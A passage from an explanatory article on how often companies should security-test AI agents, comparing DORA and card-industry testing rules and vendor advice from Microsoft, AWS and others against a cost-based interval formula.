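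The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms, known as DORA, follow a similar pattern. According to *Digital operational resilience testing*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, firms must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year and after larger changes, incidents or upgrades. The most important firms must also undergo threat-led tests, in which testers imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems. The legal text, reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*, requires these tests at least every three years and lets the regulator ask a particular firm to test more or less often. The attack phase alone lasts at least 12 weeks, and the FMA calls the tests very resource-intensive.

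In both sets of rules, the cheaper test has the shorter interval, as the formula suggests. Because the interval grows with the square root of the cost, quarterly scans and annual penetration tests would both be right, all else being equal, if a penetration test cost 16 times as much as a scan. For yearly and three-yearly tests, the ratio would be nine. These ratios are plausible, but none of these texts includes a calculation or a comparison of firms that tested at different intervals. The card standard's stated objective is to test "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks and threats", and it requires testing at least every 12 months without explaining how often would be enough.

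It is also unclear how the rules on significant changes apply to agents. The card requirement mentions infrastructure and application upgrades but not a new version of a supplier's AI model. An agent with access to card data could therefore behave quite differently after a model update that its operator doesn't consider significant.

DORA lets several financial firms that depend on one technology supplier share a single threat-led test of it, an arrangement that would also suit companies using the same agent. If ten companies that use the same email assistant split the cost of a $40,000 campaign, each would pay $4,000, and the best interval for each would fall from two months to 19 days. A shared test would find weaknesses in the common product but miss any that came from one company's own prompts or permissions.

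### What companies recommend

Microsoft gives the clearest schedule for agents. It suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones every six months, with extra scans after significant changes such as a model upgrade or a new tool. Under the formula, an agent with four times the expected losses (vhL) should be tested twice as often, so the two schedules would suit agents whose expected losses differ by about a factor of four. Microsoft calls its schedule a reasonable starting point but offers no data to support it. On the same page, it recommends its own product for scheduling the scans.

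*AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, advises companies to run automated scans on a schedule and every time they deploy an agent. Human-led exercises should follow a "regular cadence" that matches the risk, but AWS doesn't say how often that is for any given level of risk. It warns that companies waste the exercise if they don't follow up each finding until it is fixed. AWS, too, recommends its own testing service.

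Dziemian and colleagues planned to update the Arena every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models, because fixed tests soon go out of date. They note that leading models scored above 90 per cent on several well-known ability tests within a year of the tests' release. That is a reason to replace a test within a year, but it doesn't show that three months is the right interval. In summer 2026, the Arena ran monthly rounds, which was more often than planned.

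Many of the calls for continuous testing come from companies that sell it. Adversa AI's *Red teaming agentic AI* recommends periodic manual tests for low-stakes agents that rarely change, continuous testing for highly exposed agents that change often, and scheduled retests for those in between. Adversa sells a continuous testing platform and gives no figures for the boundaries between these groups. Synack, which sells penetration tests, similarly calls the yearly requirement for card companies "a floor, not a target" in its *PCI DSS Penetration Testing Requirements*.

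The sellers of continuous testing may still be right. Adversa's advice depends on how fast the agent changes and how exposed it is, much as the formula does. Adversa also concedes that automation can't replace expert judgement, and that findings pile up if nobody is responsible for acting on them. But continuous testing has only a small advantage over frequent campaigns with the same total effort. A company that gets much better results after buying a continuous service is probably benefiting from more testing, cheaper testing or a quicker response to changes.

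### What each interval assumes

The formula also works in reverse, to show how likely attacks would have to be for a given interval to be the best choice. For the assistant in the first example, with q at 1:

| Interval | Where it appears | Yearly chance that attackers exploit an open weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Microsoft, high-risk agents; the Arena's plan | 10% |
| 6 months | Microsoft, lower-risk agents; the EU code's reports | 2.6% |
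| 12 months | Penetration tests for card companies | 0.7% |

Quarterly testing therefore suits this assistant if attackers exploit its weaknesses about as often as researchers rediscover flaws in ordinary software. Annual testing would be right only if fewer than 1 per cent of open weaknesses led to an attack within a year. That limit rises to 2.6 per cent if the company also tests after every visible change and catches three quarters of new weaknesses that way. An agent with smaller potential losses could safely go longer between tests. If each attack cost $20,000 instead of $500,000, annual testing would be the best choice when about 15 per cent of open weaknesses led to an attack within a year.
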